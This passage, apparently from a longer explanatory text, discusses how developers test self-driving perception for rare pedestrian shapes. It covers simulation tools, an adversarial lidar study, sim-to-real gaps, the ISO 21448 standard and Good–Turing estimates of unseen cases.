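Developers can also add a rare shape to a test scene, for example by altering a recording of a real drive. *UniSim* (2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, reconstructs a recorded drive in three dimensions. Engineers can then remove, add or move road users, and the simulator calculates what the cameras and lidar would have recorded. The street, the parked cars and most of the sensor noise come from the original recording. An engineer could take one night-time drive and add a hundred different people pushing bicycles, each at several distances.

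A computer can also search for shapes that cause failures. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu, Ren and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit used an algorithm to design an object for a car's roof. When they inserted it into recorded lidar scans, the detector missed the car beneath it 80 percent of the time. This supports the suspicion that something attached to a familiar road user can keep a detector from recognizing that road user. The support is limited, because this object was designed to make the detector fail and a bicycle is not the worst possible shape.

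Newer systems generate the whole scene. In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces matching camera images and lidar data. Its examples included a tornado and an elephant on the road, which Waymo's fleet is unlikely to record often enough to be useful. In 2025, Waymo also described a separate "critic" model for detecting poor driving.

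The main objection to simulation is that an odd shape may produce different sensor data in a simulator than on the road. A lidar pulse that clips a spoke can return two echoes, one from the wheel and one from the road behind. Reflectors can return far more light than cloth does, and a moving person appears slightly smeared in a sweep. If the simulator leaves these effects out, the classifier may recognise the simulated bicycle easily and fail on a real one, or the reverse. A model trained on ordinary traffic to generate scenes may also draw pushed bicycles wrongly, because its training data may include few of them.

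Manivasagam and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, measured part of this difference. They built digital copies of real scenes, simulated the lidar in each copy, and compared how the driving software responded to the real and simulated data. Motion blur, the reflectance of materials and the exact shape of road users all affected how closely the two responses matched. The effect of shape is a problem for simulating rare appearances, because developers are least likely to have modelled unusual shapes accurately.

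Developers have to compare simulated and real results run by run. Suppose a classifier fails in 20 of 100 real track runs with a pushed bicycle, and in 20 of the 100 matching simulated runs. The failure rates are the same, but if only four of the failures occur in the same runs, that is the overlap expected by chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 100), and the simulator does not help identify which situations are dangerous. If 18 coincide, developers have good reason to trust the simulator for similar shapes. This check would still require real runs, but perhaps a few hundred instead of several thousand.

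The overall risk is the frequency of each kind of pedestrian multiplied by the system's failure rate for that kind, summed over all kinds. Simulation and track tests can estimate the failure rates, but the frequencies have to come from traffic, however accurate the simulator is. If one pedestrian in 2,000 pushes a bicycle and the system fails in one of every 1,000 such encounters, pedestrians pushing bicycles account for one failure per 2 million pedestrians. Estimating the two quantities separately takes much less effort than waiting for the failures to happen.

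### The search for unknown hazards

All of these methods work best for shapes that someone has already thought of or recorded. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, explicitly addresses those that no one has. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as in Tempe.

The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Once a developer learns that the classifier misclassifies people pushing bicycles, that situation becomes a known hazard, and the developer can fix the software or restrict where the vehicle drives. Under the standard, developers should reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. They should combine analysis, simulation, track tests and road driving, and look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances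 that turn a limitation of the system into dangerous behaviour.

Critics can object that nobody can show that an unknown group is small. That is too strong, because statisticians have a way to estimate it. The Good–Turing estimate uses the kinds that have turned up exactly once. If n pedestrians include m kinds of outline that occurred only once, the chance that the next pedestrian is of a completely new kind is about

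m/n.

If reviewers sort 100,000 pedestrians and find 40 kinds of outline that each occur once, about one pedestrian in 2,500 will be of a kind they have never recorded. A fleet that passes 10,000 pedestrians a day would meet about four such pedestrians a day. If reviewers instead sort 1 million pedestrians and find 100 kinds that each occur once, the fleet would meet about one pedestrian of an unrecorded kind a day.

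Most new kinds of appearance would do no harm, because a classifier can recognise many people who look unlike any of its examples. The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers divide the kinds, and on whether next year's streets resemble last year's. If a city introduces rental scooters, the estimate changes within weeks. Developers can still track it over time, and if it stops falling while the fleet keeps driving, the software will continue to encounter outlines that no test has covered.
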